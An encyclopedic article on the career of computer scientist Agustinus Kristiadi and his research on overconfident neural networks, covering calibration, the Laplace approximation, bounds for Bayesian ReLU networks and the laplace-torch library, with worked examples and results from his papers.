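# Agustinus Kristiadi: career and research, from Tübingen to the Vector Institute and Western University

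## Education, posts and the problem of overconfident neural networks

Agustinus Kristiadi is a computer scientist who works on uncertainty in machine learning. He studies how to tell when a model's prediction can be trusted and how to make good decisions when it may not be. He is an assistant professor in the Department of Computer Science at Western University in London, Ontario, and a faculty affiliate of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Much of his research concerns neural networks that give very high probabilities to wrong or groundless answers, and the Laplace approximation, a way to correct this that takes little computation.

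According to Kristiadi's *Resume*, the Western post is tenure-track and both appointments began in July 2025. The Vector Institute's profile, *Agustinus Kristiadi*, still listed both posts in December 2026. Pages that describe him as a postdoctoral fellow in Toronto are out of date.

### Career and honours

Kristiadi comes from Bandung, Indonesia, and studied software engineering at Universitas Atma Jaya Yogyakarta from August 2009 to January 2013. His bachelor's thesis used particle swarm optimization to divide images into regions. In this search method, many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. From April 2013 to December 2015 he was a software engineer at GDP Venture in Indonesia. On an older homepage, he also lists a research assistantship in Yogyakarta in 2016 and 2017.

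Kristiadi took his master's degree at the University of Bonn between April 2017 and April 2019, with Asja Fischer and Jens Lehmann. Some of his work there was on dialogue systems and on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. His master's thesis, his first work on predictive uncertainty, was about the compound density network. In this design, one network takes the input and produces a probability distribution over the weights (the adjustable numbers) of a second network, whose predictions are then averaged over that distribution. The paper version, *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Compound Density Networks* (Kristiadi, Däubener and Fischer, 2019), reported that such a network was much less confident on unfamiliar images than several rival methods.

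In June 2019 Kristiadi moved to the University of Tübingen for a doctorate with Philipp Hennig and Matthias Hein, and passed the oral examination on 13 January 2023. The next month he joined the Vector Institute as a Distinguished Postdoctoral Fellow. He stayed until June 2025, working mainly with Alán Aspuru-Guzik and Pascal Poupart on uncertainty and decision-making, with applications in chemistry. According to an older Vector Institute profile, he also mentored underrepresented students in Canada under the IBET PhD Project.

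The honour most directly tied to Kristiadi's doctorate is a 2023 best-thesis award from "Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning", a priority programme of the German Research Foundation (DFG). The DFG's senate established the programme in May 2020 to run for six years, according to the foundation's *Priority Programme “Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning” (SPP 2298)*. The following year's prize was 2,000 euros for research purposes, according to the University of Münster's *Best thesis award for Adrian Riekert* (2024), and the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) reported another winner, Sohir Maskey, in November 2026.

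His other honours come from conferences, where machine learning researchers publish most of their work. NeurIPS, one of the largest, selected papers of his as spotlights in 2021, 2023 and 2025, which by his own figures put them in the top 3 or 4 percent. He was first author of the 2021 and 2023 papers. The 2025 paper, on simulating the motion of molecules, has Filippo Bigi as first author and Kristiadi as third of four. In 2021 he also had a long talk at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI (top 6 percent), and ICML, another large conference, ranked him among its top 10 percent of reviewers. Kristiadi lists himself as sponsorship chair of the AISTATS conference and program chair of ProbML, both in 2026.

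### Confidence and calibration

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. In a neural network classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. People read these numbers as probabilities, and the highest is the classifier's *confidence*.

This arithmetic cannot assign any probability to "none of the above". If a network has learned only the ten digits and is given a picture of the letter B, it still divides all its probability among the digits. The most sensible output available is 0.1 for each, but in practice one digit often gets far more.

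*Overconfidence* is confidence higher than a model's accuracy or evidence warrants. It can occur near the training data, where a network may assign 95 percent confidence to images it classifies correctly only 80 percent of the time. It can also occur far from the training data, where the network has no evidence and its confidence means very little.

A classifier is *well calibrated*, rather than overconfident, when its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are right. Kristiadi's doctoral thesis, *Low-Cost Bayesian Methods for Fixing Neural Networks’ Overconfidence* (2022), gives the standard example of a well-calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.6 and gets 60 of them right. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort a classifier's predictions on a test set into bins by confidence, find the gap between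 average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. If half of the predictions have confidence 0.9 and 80 percent of them are right, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and 60 percent of them are right, the error is 0.05.

A classifier that reports a confidence of 0.6 for every input and is right 60 percent of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is useless for separating good predictions from bad ones. Calibration also depends on the inputs used to measure it, so a good result on test images that resemble the training images is weak evidence about calibration on *out-of-distribution data*, inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain.

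Experiments on compound density networks show how overconfident neural networks can be. Kristiadi and colleagues trained several kinds of model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then tested them on notMNIST, which contains letters in the same image format. A deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks with averaged predictions, had a mean confidence of 0.970 on the digits and still 0.740 on the letters. The compound density network scored 0.978 and 0.430, a large improvement, though 0.430 is still far above the 0.1 that would express complete ignorance. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with one hidden layer of 100 units. In a harder test, with pictures of clothing and the same pictures upside down, the compound density network did only about as well as the other methods.

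Reliable confidence estimates matter in practice because they let a system pass doubtful cases to a human expert. Kristiadi's thesis mentions self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis, where a confident mistake could be disastrous. He and 23 co-authors, including Papamarkou, Skoularidou and Palla, turned to language models in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (2024). The paper points to out-of-distribution prompts as evidence that large language models urgently need reliable estimates of their uncertainty. Another approach is to improve language models' confidence estimates with reinforcement learning, which means further training on rewards. MCML publicized a conference paper that does this in October 2026.

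### From one setting of the weights to many

Kristiadi approaches the problem from Bayesian statistics. On this view, networks are overconfident partly because ordinary training keeps a single setting of the weights and ignores others that would fit the data about as well. Those settings may give similar predictions on familiar inputs but very different ones on unfamiliar inputs, and keeping only one setting hides this difference.

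Bayes' rule gives a way to keep them all. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the weights before seeing any data. The *likelihood* is the probability that a given setting of the weights assigns to the observed data. Multiplying the two, and dividing by a constant so that the total is one, gives the *posterior*, the probability distribution over the weights after seeing the data.

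Ordinary training also fits this picture. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of a likelihood. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, is (up to a constant) the negative logarithm of a bell-shaped Gaussian prior centred on zero. Minimizing their sum therefore amounts to searching for the peak of the posterior, although training may reach only a local peak. Statisticians call the location of the peak the maximum a posteriori, or *MAP*, estimate. It is a *point estimate*, a single setting of the weights, and contains no information about how broad the peak is.

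A *Bayesian neural network* averages its predictions over a distribution of weights instead of using one setting, which lowers its confidence. For example, if a network that chooses between two classes gives an input a score of 3, the logistic function, the two-class relative of softmax, turns that score into a probability of 0.95. If the plausible weights produce scores scattered around 3 with a standard deviation of 3, some scores are negative and favour the other class, so the average probability drops to about 0.80. As long as the scatter is symmetric, the average moves towards one half without crossing it, so the network still picks the same class, but with lower confidence.

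Kristiadi's master's project includes a small demonstration of the same point. He and his co-authors drew 20 noisy points from a cubic curve between −4 and 4, then examined the models' predictions between −6 and 6. The compound density network's predictions were highly confident everywhere, even where there was no data, when they trained it to a single best setting. Inferring a posterior instead made its uncertainty grow where there was no data, as it should.

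The constant in Bayes' rule is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. A network may have millions of weights, and its output depends on them in a complicated, nonlinear way, so nobody can compute the integral exactly. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods approximate the posterior by drawing samples from it. They become accurate if the sampling goes on long enough, which can take a very long time for a large network. Variational Bayes fits a simple distribution to the posterior, but it needs its own training run, so it doesn't help someone who already has a finished network. The Laplace approximation is cruder than either but requires much less computation. It is a *post-hoc method*, which means one can apply it to a trained network without retraining.

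### The Laplace approximation

The idea is to replace the posterior with a Gaussian that matches it at the peak. Take the logarithm of the posterior and approximate it near the MAP estimate by a second-order Taylor expansion, which consists of a constant, a slope term and a curvature term. At a peak the slope is zero, so only the constant and the curvature remain, and the logarithm of the posterior becomes an upside-down parabola. The exponential of an upside-down parabola is a Gaussian, and the normalizing constant of a Gaussian is known, so the impossible integral disappears. What is left is

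$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\approx\; \mathcal{N}\big(\theta \mid \theta_{\mathrm{MAP}},\, \Lambda^{-1}\big), \qquad \Lambda = -\nabla^2_\theta \log p(\theta \mid D)\,\Big|_{\theta_{\mathrm{MAP}}}$$

Here θ stands for the weights and D for the data. The Gaussian has its mean at the peak, and its covariance is the inverse of Λ, the matrix of second derivatives (the *Hessian*) of the negative log-posterior. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the peak is sharp, because the data constrain the weights there, and wide in directions where the peak is nearly flat, because many settings of the weights fit almost equally well.

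A coin example shows how this works and where it fails. Suppose a coin comes up heads 8 times in 10 throws, and every value of p, its probability of heads, seemed equally likely beforehand. The posterior is then proportional to p⁸(1 − p)², which peaks at p = 0.8. The curvature at the peak is the second derivative of the negative log posterior, 8/0.8² + 2/0.2² = 12.5 + 50 = 62.5. The variance is the inverse of the curvature, 0.016, so the Laplace approximation is a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and standard deviation of about 0.126.

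The Gaussian describes the posterior fairly well near 0.8, and its normalizing constant is within about 5 percent of the true one. But the value 1 lies only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the Gaussian puts about 6 percent of its mass above 1, which is impossible for a probability. It also puts too little mass on the other side. The exact posterior, which is available for this coin, gives a 3.3 percent chance that the coin favours tails, while the Gaussian gives 0.9 percent. The approximation uses only the height and curvature at one point, so it can't capture the true posterior's lopsided shape or the fact that it stops at 1.

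More data help. With 80 heads in 100 throws, the curvature rises to 625 and the standard deviation falls to 0.04. The value 1 is then five standard deviations from the peak, so almost no probability falls on the impossible values above 1.

A neural network is a harder case than the coin. Its posterior usually has many peaks, and a single Gaussian covers only the area around the one that training found. The curvature is also now a matrix, the Hessian, instead of one number. For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a million rows and a million columns, or 10¹² entries, far too many to store and invert in the ordinary way. Using the method on a network of that size requires simplifying the matrix or applying the approximation to only some of the weights.

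## Doctoral research with Hennig and Hein: confidence far from the training data

Kristiadi's doctoral work started with an extreme case of overconfidence on inputs very far from the training data. In his thesis acknowledgements, he names Philipp Hennig as his main supervisor and Matthias Hein as his second. Jörg Stückler was the third member of his advisory committee, and Hennig and Robert Bamler examined the thesis.

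Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig wrote two papers on this extreme case, and Kristiadi estimates each person's contribution in his thesis. For the first paper, he credits himself with 80 percent of the ideas, 85 percent of the writing and all of the analysis, experiments and code. For the second, he credits Hennig with 25 percent of the ideas, Hein with 10 percent of the analysis, and himself with all of the experiments and code.

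Kristiadi's stated motivation is safety. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) treats robustness and uncertainty quantification as part of AI safety, because neural networks are now used in areas where mistakes are dangerous. In his thesis, he wants doubtful cases passed to a human expert for the same reason.

### Why confidence grows with distance

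Both papers build on a theorem about ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z). In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018; published at CVPR 2019), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers makes the network's confidence tend to 1.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Each unit either outputs zero or passes on the value it receives. As long as no unit switches between the two, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A finite network has finitely many on-off patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and the outermost ones extend to infinity.

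As an input x is multiplied by a growing number δ, the point δx eventually stays in a single outer region. There, each class score changes linearly with δ. Because the scores have different slopes, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to the distance, and softmax turns this growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. With two classes, a gap of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995.

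The theorem assumes that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in the same region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. It also explains why temperature scaling, a common calibration method, can't solve the problem. Dividing all the scores by one constant makes the gap grow more slowly, but still without limit. Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to give low confidence on noise images, which doesn't help someone who wants to keep a trained network unchanged.

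They also point out that the theorem needs inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. This matters for judging Kristiadi's papers because most of their experiments use images.

### A Gaussian over the last layer

The theorem concerns a network with fixed weights. Kristiadi and colleagues studied a two-class ReLU network whose weights instead follow a Gaussian distribution. They found that a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights is enough to keep the limit of the confidence below 1.

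Let φ(x) stand for the output of all the layers before the last. If the last layer's weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, the network's score for x has mean μᵀφ(x) and variance φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). The prediction is the average of the logistic function over these scores, and this average has no exact formula. The *probit approximation* replaces the logistic function with a similar S-shaped curve, the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian, for which the average does have a formula. The probability of the first class is then approximately σ(z(x)), where σ is the logistic function and

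$$z(x) = \frac{\mu^\top \phi(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)}}$$

With μ at the point estimate, the numerator is the score of the ordinary network. The denominator is at least 1 and grows with the uncertainty about the score. Dividing the score by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the decision boundary stays where it was and each input keeps the class the ordinary network gave it.

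Far from the data, φ(δx) grows in proportion to δ. The numerator therefore grows in proportion to δ, and so does the denominator, which is the square root of a quadratic. Their ratio levels off, and the confidence has the bound

$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \sigma\big(|z(\delta x)|\big) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

Here λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, which is the variance of the weights in the direction where they are most certain. If it is positive, the bound is below 1. The Gaussian need not resemble the true posterior, or even come from Bayes' rule. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the layers, but the last-layer bound matters more in practice because the last-layer method takes so little computation.

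Suppose a network has a single feature, x itself, and a last-layer weight with mean 2 and variance 4. The ordinary score is 2x, so at x = 10 it is 20, and the point estimate's confidence is about two billionths below 1. The variance of the score there is 4 × 10² = 400, which reduces z to 1.59 and the confidence to about 0.83. This confidence barely changes as x increases further, because its limit is also about 0.83.

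The bound can also be nearly worthless. If the weight's variance is 0.04 instead of 4, the limit is 0.9999999. The size of the covariance is therefore crucial, and in a Laplace approximation it depends partly on the prior variance. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence falls as the prior variance rises, and that it approaches the point estimate's confidence as the prior variance goes to zero. But a very large prior variance would also make the network unsure about familiar inputs, so they picked a value that gave good predictions on held-out images and high uncertainty on images of uniform noise.

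### Results on noise and on real images

The experiments mainly used a last-layer Laplace approximation, which covers only the weights of the final layer. For the two-class tests, Kristiadi and colleagues used the two classes in each image collection that are hardest to tell apart. They generated 2,000 images of uniform noise, multiplied the pixel values by 100 and averaged the results over 10 trials. On this noise, an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, had a mean confidence of 98.9 percent. Temperature scaling lowered it only to 97.6 percent, while last-layer Laplace lowered it to 50.6 percent, close to the ideal of 50.

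The test favoured the method, since they had also tuned the prior variance on uniform noise, though unscaled. Confidence on the real test photographs also fell, from 96.3 to 76.4 percent, a large drop for a method meant to preserve confidence on familiar inputs.

The theorem covers only two classes, but the effect usually also appeared in tests with more classes when the noise was multiplied by 2,000. Mean confidence fell from 98.7 to 17.4 percent on CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, and from 99.5 to 5.9 percent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

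On the ten digits of MNIST, confidence barely fell, from 100.0 to 99.9 percent. Kristiadi and colleagues write that on scaled noise "all the Bayesian methods perform well", and do not discuss this failure. Two other, more elaborate methods gave much lower confidence on the same noise. A Laplace approximation over all the layers, with a compact "Kronecker-factored" form of the curvature matrix, gave 55.6 percent. A network with a Gaussian process as its last layer gave 58.6 percent, but it needs its own training run.

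On real images from other collections, last-layer Laplace mainly lowered the network's confidence and only slightly improved its ability to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. When the CIFAR-10 network saw photographs of house numbers, its mean confidence fell from 62.5 to 45.9 percent with the method. But the chance that a random CIFAR-10 photograph got a higher confidence than a random house-number photograph rose only from 95.8 to 96.4 percent.

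Last-layer Laplace had a clearer advantage in speed. It took 1.7 seconds to predict on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and 151 seconds for the all-layer Kronecker version. It averaged over 100 random draws of the weights, while the all-layer version used only 20. It was still faster because a new draw of the last layer's weights does not require running the rest of the network again.

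In a post for the website Machine Learning for Science, Kristiadi and Hennig wrote that for ReLU networks the approach "prevents overconfidence on out of distribution data". This claim is broader than what they had proved. Their proof bounds confidence only for two classes and in the limit of infinite distance from the training data, and the bound may still be high.

### Infinitely many ReLU features

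Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig soon raised the problem of the loose bound themselves. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, they trace it to the rate at which uncertainty grows. Far from the data, the variance of a Bayesian ReLU network's score grows quadratically with distance, so its standard deviation grows linearly, as fast as the score. Confidence can fall to an even split only if the standard deviation grows faster than the score.

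Their repair adds more ReLU functions. Place functions of the form max(0, x − c) at regular intervals along a line, one for each starting point c, and give each an independent random weight with mean zero. The further out x lies, the more of these functions are active. As their number goes to infinity, and the variance of each weight shrinks to match, the variance of their sum at a positive x becomes

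$$\sigma^2 \int_0^x (x-c)^2\, dc \;=\; \frac{\sigma^2 x^3}{3}$$

where σ² now denotes a constant that sets the overall scale. The variance is cubic, so the standard deviation outgrows any linear score. The infinite sum is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, defined by a mean and a covariance function. To cover the whole input space, Kristiadi and colleagues mirror the construction for negative values and average it over the input's dimensions.

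They then add a random function from this Gaussian process to the output of a trained Bayesian network. The function has mean zero, so it does not change the network's average scores. Its variance is close to zero near the origin, and one can centre and scale the data to lie there. The extra uncertainty then hardly affects familiar inputs, and they do not have to fit the Gaussian process to the data, which would take a great deal of computation. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence tends to 1/C for any number of classes C, although the proof relies on a linear approximation of the network and a multi-class version of the probit approximation.

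In the earlier example, adding a variance of 0.1x³ makes almost no difference at x = 1, where the confidence stays at about 0.78. At x = 100 it lowers the confidence from 0.83 to about 0.70, and at x = 10,000 to about 0.53. The confidence approaches one half slowly because z shrinks only with the square root of the distance.

Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that Alexander Meinke and Hein had already achieved uniform confidence far from the data for non-Bayesian networks, by estimating the density of the data. Their own method was the first to achieve it for Bayesian networks, and it works on a network that has already been trained.

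The added variance grows slowly near the data, so it has little effect on images, which are never far from the data in pixel space. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also applied the construction to the outputs of the network's hidden layers, where two images with similar pixels can be far apart. They tuned a separate scale for the added variance in each layer, using either held-out real images alone or synthetic noise images as well.

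To measure detection, they set a confidence threshold that let through 95 percent of the familiar test images and counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. Last-layer Laplace alone had a false positive rate of 29.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 24.8 percent on MNIST, averaged over several collections of unfamiliar images. With noise in the tuning, these averages fell to 24.2 and 3.6 percent. The separate rates in the appendix average somewhat higher, but they show where the MNIST improvement comes from. The rate fell from 99.7 percent to zero for uniform noise, but only from 23.3 to 21.7 percent for handwritten letters, which look much more like digits.

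Detection improved, but calibration became "slightly worse", as Kristiadi and colleagues put it. In their own table, the expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.8 to 12.5 percent, almost back to the ordinary network's 13.9 percent. On MNIST it rose from 14.0 to 19.6 percent. The network had become underconfident. Its average confidence on CIFAR-10's test images was 85.9 percent, while its accuracy was 94.3 percent.

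Tuning on real images alone kept the CIFAR-10 calibration error at 3.6 percent but hardly improved the false positive rate, which was 29.6 percent. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that a single scale per layer can't produce both high variance on unfamiliar images and low variance on training images close to them. They recommend tuning on real images alone when calibration on familiar data matters more.

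### Later work on these results

Researchers still cite the last-layer paper, for example in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) and *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026). *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) addresses a more specific challenge to the Gaussian itself, which comes from a symmetry of ReLU networks. One can double the weights going into a unit and halve the weights coming out of it without changing the network's output.

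Because of this symmetry, no amount of data can single out one setting of the weights. A Gaussian prior still makes it possible to compute a Laplace approximation, but the usual large-sample justification, which worked for the coin, no longer holds. This is a reason to doubt that a Laplace approximation over all the layers resembles the true posterior. The last-layer bound still holds, because it applies to any Gaussian with positive variance in every direction. Last-layer Laplace also avoids the symmetry between layers because it keeps the earlier weights fixed.

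Other methods also use the fact that a growing input ends up in a single outer region. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts the responses of single cells, relies on a theorem from an earlier model, NatPN. The theorem uses this fact to show that, under mild conditions, a model's measure of evidence shrinks to zero far from the training data. NatPN puts a probability density on the network's internal features and needs no distribution over the weights. Kristiadi returned to the problem in 2024 as a co-author of a method for point-estimated networks.

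## Making Laplace approximations practical: the laplace-torch library and its authors

The main obstacle to using the Laplace approximation on large networks is the size of the Hessian. Many of Kristiadi's experiments use WideResNet-16-4, an image classifier with about 2.75 million weights, whose full Hessian would take 30 terabytes to store.

Pierre-Simon Laplace published the approximation in 1774, and David MacKay adapted it to neural networks in 1992. *Modern Arts of Laplace Approximations*, a post on Kristiadi's website, suggests that it stayed less popular than variational Bayes and Markov chain Monte Carlo because the Hessian is large and because the method's age kept it from being "trendy". In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) describe another, practical obstacle: an efficient implementation takes hundreds of lines of code, and researchers kept writing their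 own.

The NeurIPS paper "Laplace Redux" reviews ways to avoid computing the full Hessian and compares the Laplace approximation with competing methods. It also introduces laplace-torch, a library for PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks.

Erik Daxberger of the University of Cambridge, Kristiadi, Alexander Immer of ETH Zurich, and Runa Eschenhagen of Tübingen share first authorship, and the order of their names was drawn at random. The other two authors are Matthias Bauer of DeepMind and Philipp Hennig. In his thesis, Kristiadi credits each first author with a quarter of the experiments and a quarter of the code, and all six authors with equal shares of the ideas. Some of the techniques came from their earlier papers. Daxberger had led work on applying the Laplace approximation to only some of a network's weights, and Immer on setting the prior without held-out data.

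### Four choices that make the method affordable

The Gaussian can cover all the weights or only those of the last layer. It can also cover a "subnetwork" of the weights with the largest variances, while the others stay at the point estimate. Finding the largest variances exactly would require inverting the full Hessian, so the subnetwork method estimates them with a cruder approximation.

**How to simplify the Hessian.** The exact Hessian may have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. Daxberger and colleagues therefore replace the part that comes from the data with the *generalized Gauss-Newton matrix*:

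$$G = \sum_{n=1}^{N} J(x_n)\, H_n\, J(x_n)^\top$$

Here J(xₙ) contains the derivative of every class score with respect to every weight, and Hₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores. G is the Hessian the loss would have if the scores were linear functions of the weights. G has no negative curvature for the usual loss functions. The scores are linear in the last layer's weights, so G is exact for that layer.

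G is still as large as the Hessian, so it needs a more compact form. A *diagonal* approximation keeps one number per weight and ignores all correlations. A *low-rank* approximation keeps only the directions with the strongest curvature. The *Kronecker-factored* form ignores correlations between layers but keeps an approximation of those within each layer. It builds each layer's block from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a last layer with 256 inputs and 10 outputs, and so 2,560 weights, the two matrices have 65,636 entries in total, compared with about 6.6 million in the full block.

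Daxberger and colleagues compared three of these forms on a small network trained on pictures of clothing. In the table, "detection" is the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one.

| Form of the matrix | Accuracy | Detection | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 89.4% | 83.2% | 29.5 s |
| Kronecker-factored | 89.9% | 83.6% | 30.6 s |
| Full | 89.8% | 87.6% | 62.8 s |

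They conclude that the Kronecker-factored form performs about as well as the full matrix. The two were about equally accurate, but the full matrix was four points better at detection.

**How to set the prior variance.** One can try several values and keep the one that predicts held-out data best. The Laplace approximation also offers a way that needs no held-out data, because it estimates the normalizing constant in Bayes' rule. This constant, the *marginal likelihood*, is the probability that the model and its prior assign to the training data:

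$$Z \approx p(D \mid \theta_{\mathrm{MAP}})\; p(\theta_{\mathrm{MAP}})\; (2\pi)^{d/2}\, (\det \Lambda)^{-1/2}$$

Here d is the number of weights and Λ is the curvature matrix, including the prior's contribution. One picks the prior variance that makes Z largest. Suppose a network has a single weight whose trained value is 2, and the data contribute a curvature of 1. Up to a constant factor, Z is 0.096 for a prior variance of 1, 0.274 for 4.8 and 0.098 for 100. The narrow prior makes a weight of 2 improbable, while the wide one spreads its probability over many values that the data rule out.

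The general way to compute predictions is to draw many settings of the weights and average the network's predictions. This can work badly with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the scores as linear in the weights, because the sampled networks are not linear. Using the same linear approximation for predictions is more consistent and gives a Gaussian over the scores. The multi-class probit approximation then divides each class's score by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of that score, and applies softmax.

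An alternative is the *Laplace bridge*, which Marius Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig adapted for neural networks. It turns the Gaussian over scores into a distribution over class probabilities. In Daxberger and colleagues' tests, it took no more computation than the probit approximation but usually gave worse results.

### What laplace-torch does to a trained network

The user gives the library a trained network and specifies whether it does classification or regression (predicting a number). The library goes through the training data, computes the curvature at the trained weights and stores the resulting Gaussian. It then tunes the prior variance. Neither step changes the trained weights. The user can then call the new object like the original network. It returns averaged class probabilities for classification, and a mean and a variance for regression.

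By default, the library uses a last-layer approximation with the Kronecker-factored Gauss-Newton matrix, tunes the prior by marginal likelihood and predicts with the probit formula. Using only the last layer saves computation. Daxberger and colleagues also found that applying the approximation to all the weights of an already trained network usually gave worse results, because the model then fitted the data less well. Including all the weights worked better when they tuned the prior during training, which helps when nobody knows good settings in advance.

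*Modern Arts of Laplace Approximations* describes the default as "guaranteed to preserve the accuracy" of the original network. This is strictly guaranteed only for two classes. With more classes, each score is divided by its own number, so the order can change. For example, scores of 3 and 2.5 with variances of 10 and 0 become 1.35 and 2.5, so the second class overtakes the first. Such reversals seem to have little effect in practice. In Kristiadi's thesis, a last-layer Laplace approximation left accuracy unchanged to a tenth of a percentage point on four image datasets.

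### Comparisons with other methods

Daxberger and colleagues compared the default with four rivals:

- a deep ensemble of five networks;
- variational Bayes;
- a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that stores 12 samples of the weights;
- SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the settings that the weights pass through during extra training.

They also tested a "robust" Laplace variant with a full matrix over the last layer, built from the gradients at the true training labels.

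The table shows each method's mean confidence on unfamiliar images, where lower is better, and its detection score. The memory figures are for the CIFAR-10 network.

| Method | Confidence, MNIST | Confidence, CIFAR-10 | Detection, MNIST | Detection, CIFAR-10 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.0% | 76.1% | 96.5% | 92.1% | 11 MB |
| Deep ensemble | 65.7% | 65.4% | 97.5% | 94.0% | 55 MB |
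| Variational Bayes | 73.2% | 58.8% | 95.8% | 88.7% | 22 MB |
| Monte Carlo | 69.2% | 69.4% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 132 MB |
| SWAG | 75.8% | 68.1% | 96.5% | 91.3% | 440 MB |
| Laplace, default | 67.5% | 69.0% | 96.2% | 92.2% | 12 MB |
| Laplace, robust | 56.1% | 55.7% | 96.4% | 92.4% | not given |

Both Laplace variants lower confidence on unfamiliar images, but they are hardly better than the ordinary network at distinguishing them from familiar ones. The deep ensemble is clearly best at this. The comparison also favours the robust variant, because Daxberger and colleagues picked it after preliminary tests that, for CIFAR-10, used the same three collections of unfamiliar photographs.

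The strongest argument for Laplace is its speed. The ensemble, variational Bayes and Monte Carlo took two to five times as long as the ordinary network. SWAG nearly doubled the training time and made prediction more than ten times slower. The default Laplace approximation added almost no time, since it predicts with a single pass through the network.

On ordinary test images, Daxberger and colleagues found that the default had the lowest expected calibration error of all the methods. In one CIFAR-10 experiment in Kristiadi's thesis, however, last-layer Laplace lowered this error only from 12.2 to 10.9 percent, compared with 6.1 percent for a deep ensemble and 4.5 percent for temperature scaling. This was probably because he took the prior variance from the weight decay used in training instead of tuning it. The method's calibration seems to depend heavily on the prior variance.

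Daxberger and colleagues also used five tasks from WILDS, a benchmark in which the test data come from different places, times or people than the training data. One task is to recognize tumours in tissue images from new hospitals. Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the ordinary networks and competitive with ensembles and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling is simpler, so these results are only a weak argument for using Laplace in classification. But temperature scaling does not apply to regression, such as the WILDS task of estimating wealth from satellite images.

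Two of the five tasks, recognizing toxic comments and rating the sentiment of product reviews, involve language. Both use DistilBERT, a compact language model, with only two classes in the first task and five in the second. The default method is harder to apply to large language models that generate text, because it stores about H² + K² extra numbers, where H is the number of inputs to the last layer and K the number of outputs. A model that picks the next word from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need ten billion numbers for K² alone, so the overhead would no longer be negligible.

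The Gaussian is also useful for *continual learning*, in which a network learns tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. The posterior after one task becomes the prior for the next, which discourages changes to weights that the earlier tasks depend on. Daxberger and colleagues trained a network on ten versions of MNIST, each with the pixels in a different order. With a Kronecker-factored approximation over all layers, its accuracy was still about 96 percent after the tenth task.

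### Improving confidence near the data

The guarantees in Kristiadi's earlier papers apply to inputs infinitely far from the training data. In the last part of his thesis, he presents three ways to improve confidence closer to the data.

The first, developed with Eschenhagen and Hennig, changes the shape of the posterior. A *normalizing flow* is a chain of simple, invertible transformations that bends one probability distribution into another. If F is the whole chain and q the Laplace Gaussian, the refined density is

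$$\tilde q(\tilde\theta) = q(\theta)\,\big|\det J_F(\theta)\big|^{-1}, \qquad \tilde\theta = F(\theta)$$

The determinant of F's derivative matrix J_F measures how much F stretches the space around θ, and stretching lowers the probability density. Training adjusts F to bring the refined distribution closer to the true posterior. On pictures of clothing, a five-step flow lowered the average negative log-probability of the correct class from 0.308 to 0.270. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, also reached 0.270. The refinement took about a minute on a consumer graphics card. But it covered only the last layer, so matching the sampler there doesn't mean matching the posterior of the whole network.

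Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig took a different approach with *learnable uncertainty under Laplace approximations*, or LULA. Kristiadi credits Hennig with 70 percent of the idea. The method adds hidden units to a trained network and expands each hidden layer's weight matrix W to

$$\widetilde W = \begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ \widehat W_1 & \widehat W_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros prevent the new units from affecting the original ones, and the new units' connections to the output are also zero, so the network's scores stay the same. But the Laplace approximation still assigns a variance to those output connections. In the simplest case, a new unit with output a and a connection of variance s² adds a²s² to the variance of a score. Training the new units can therefore raise uncertainty on unfamiliar images and keep it low on familiar ones.

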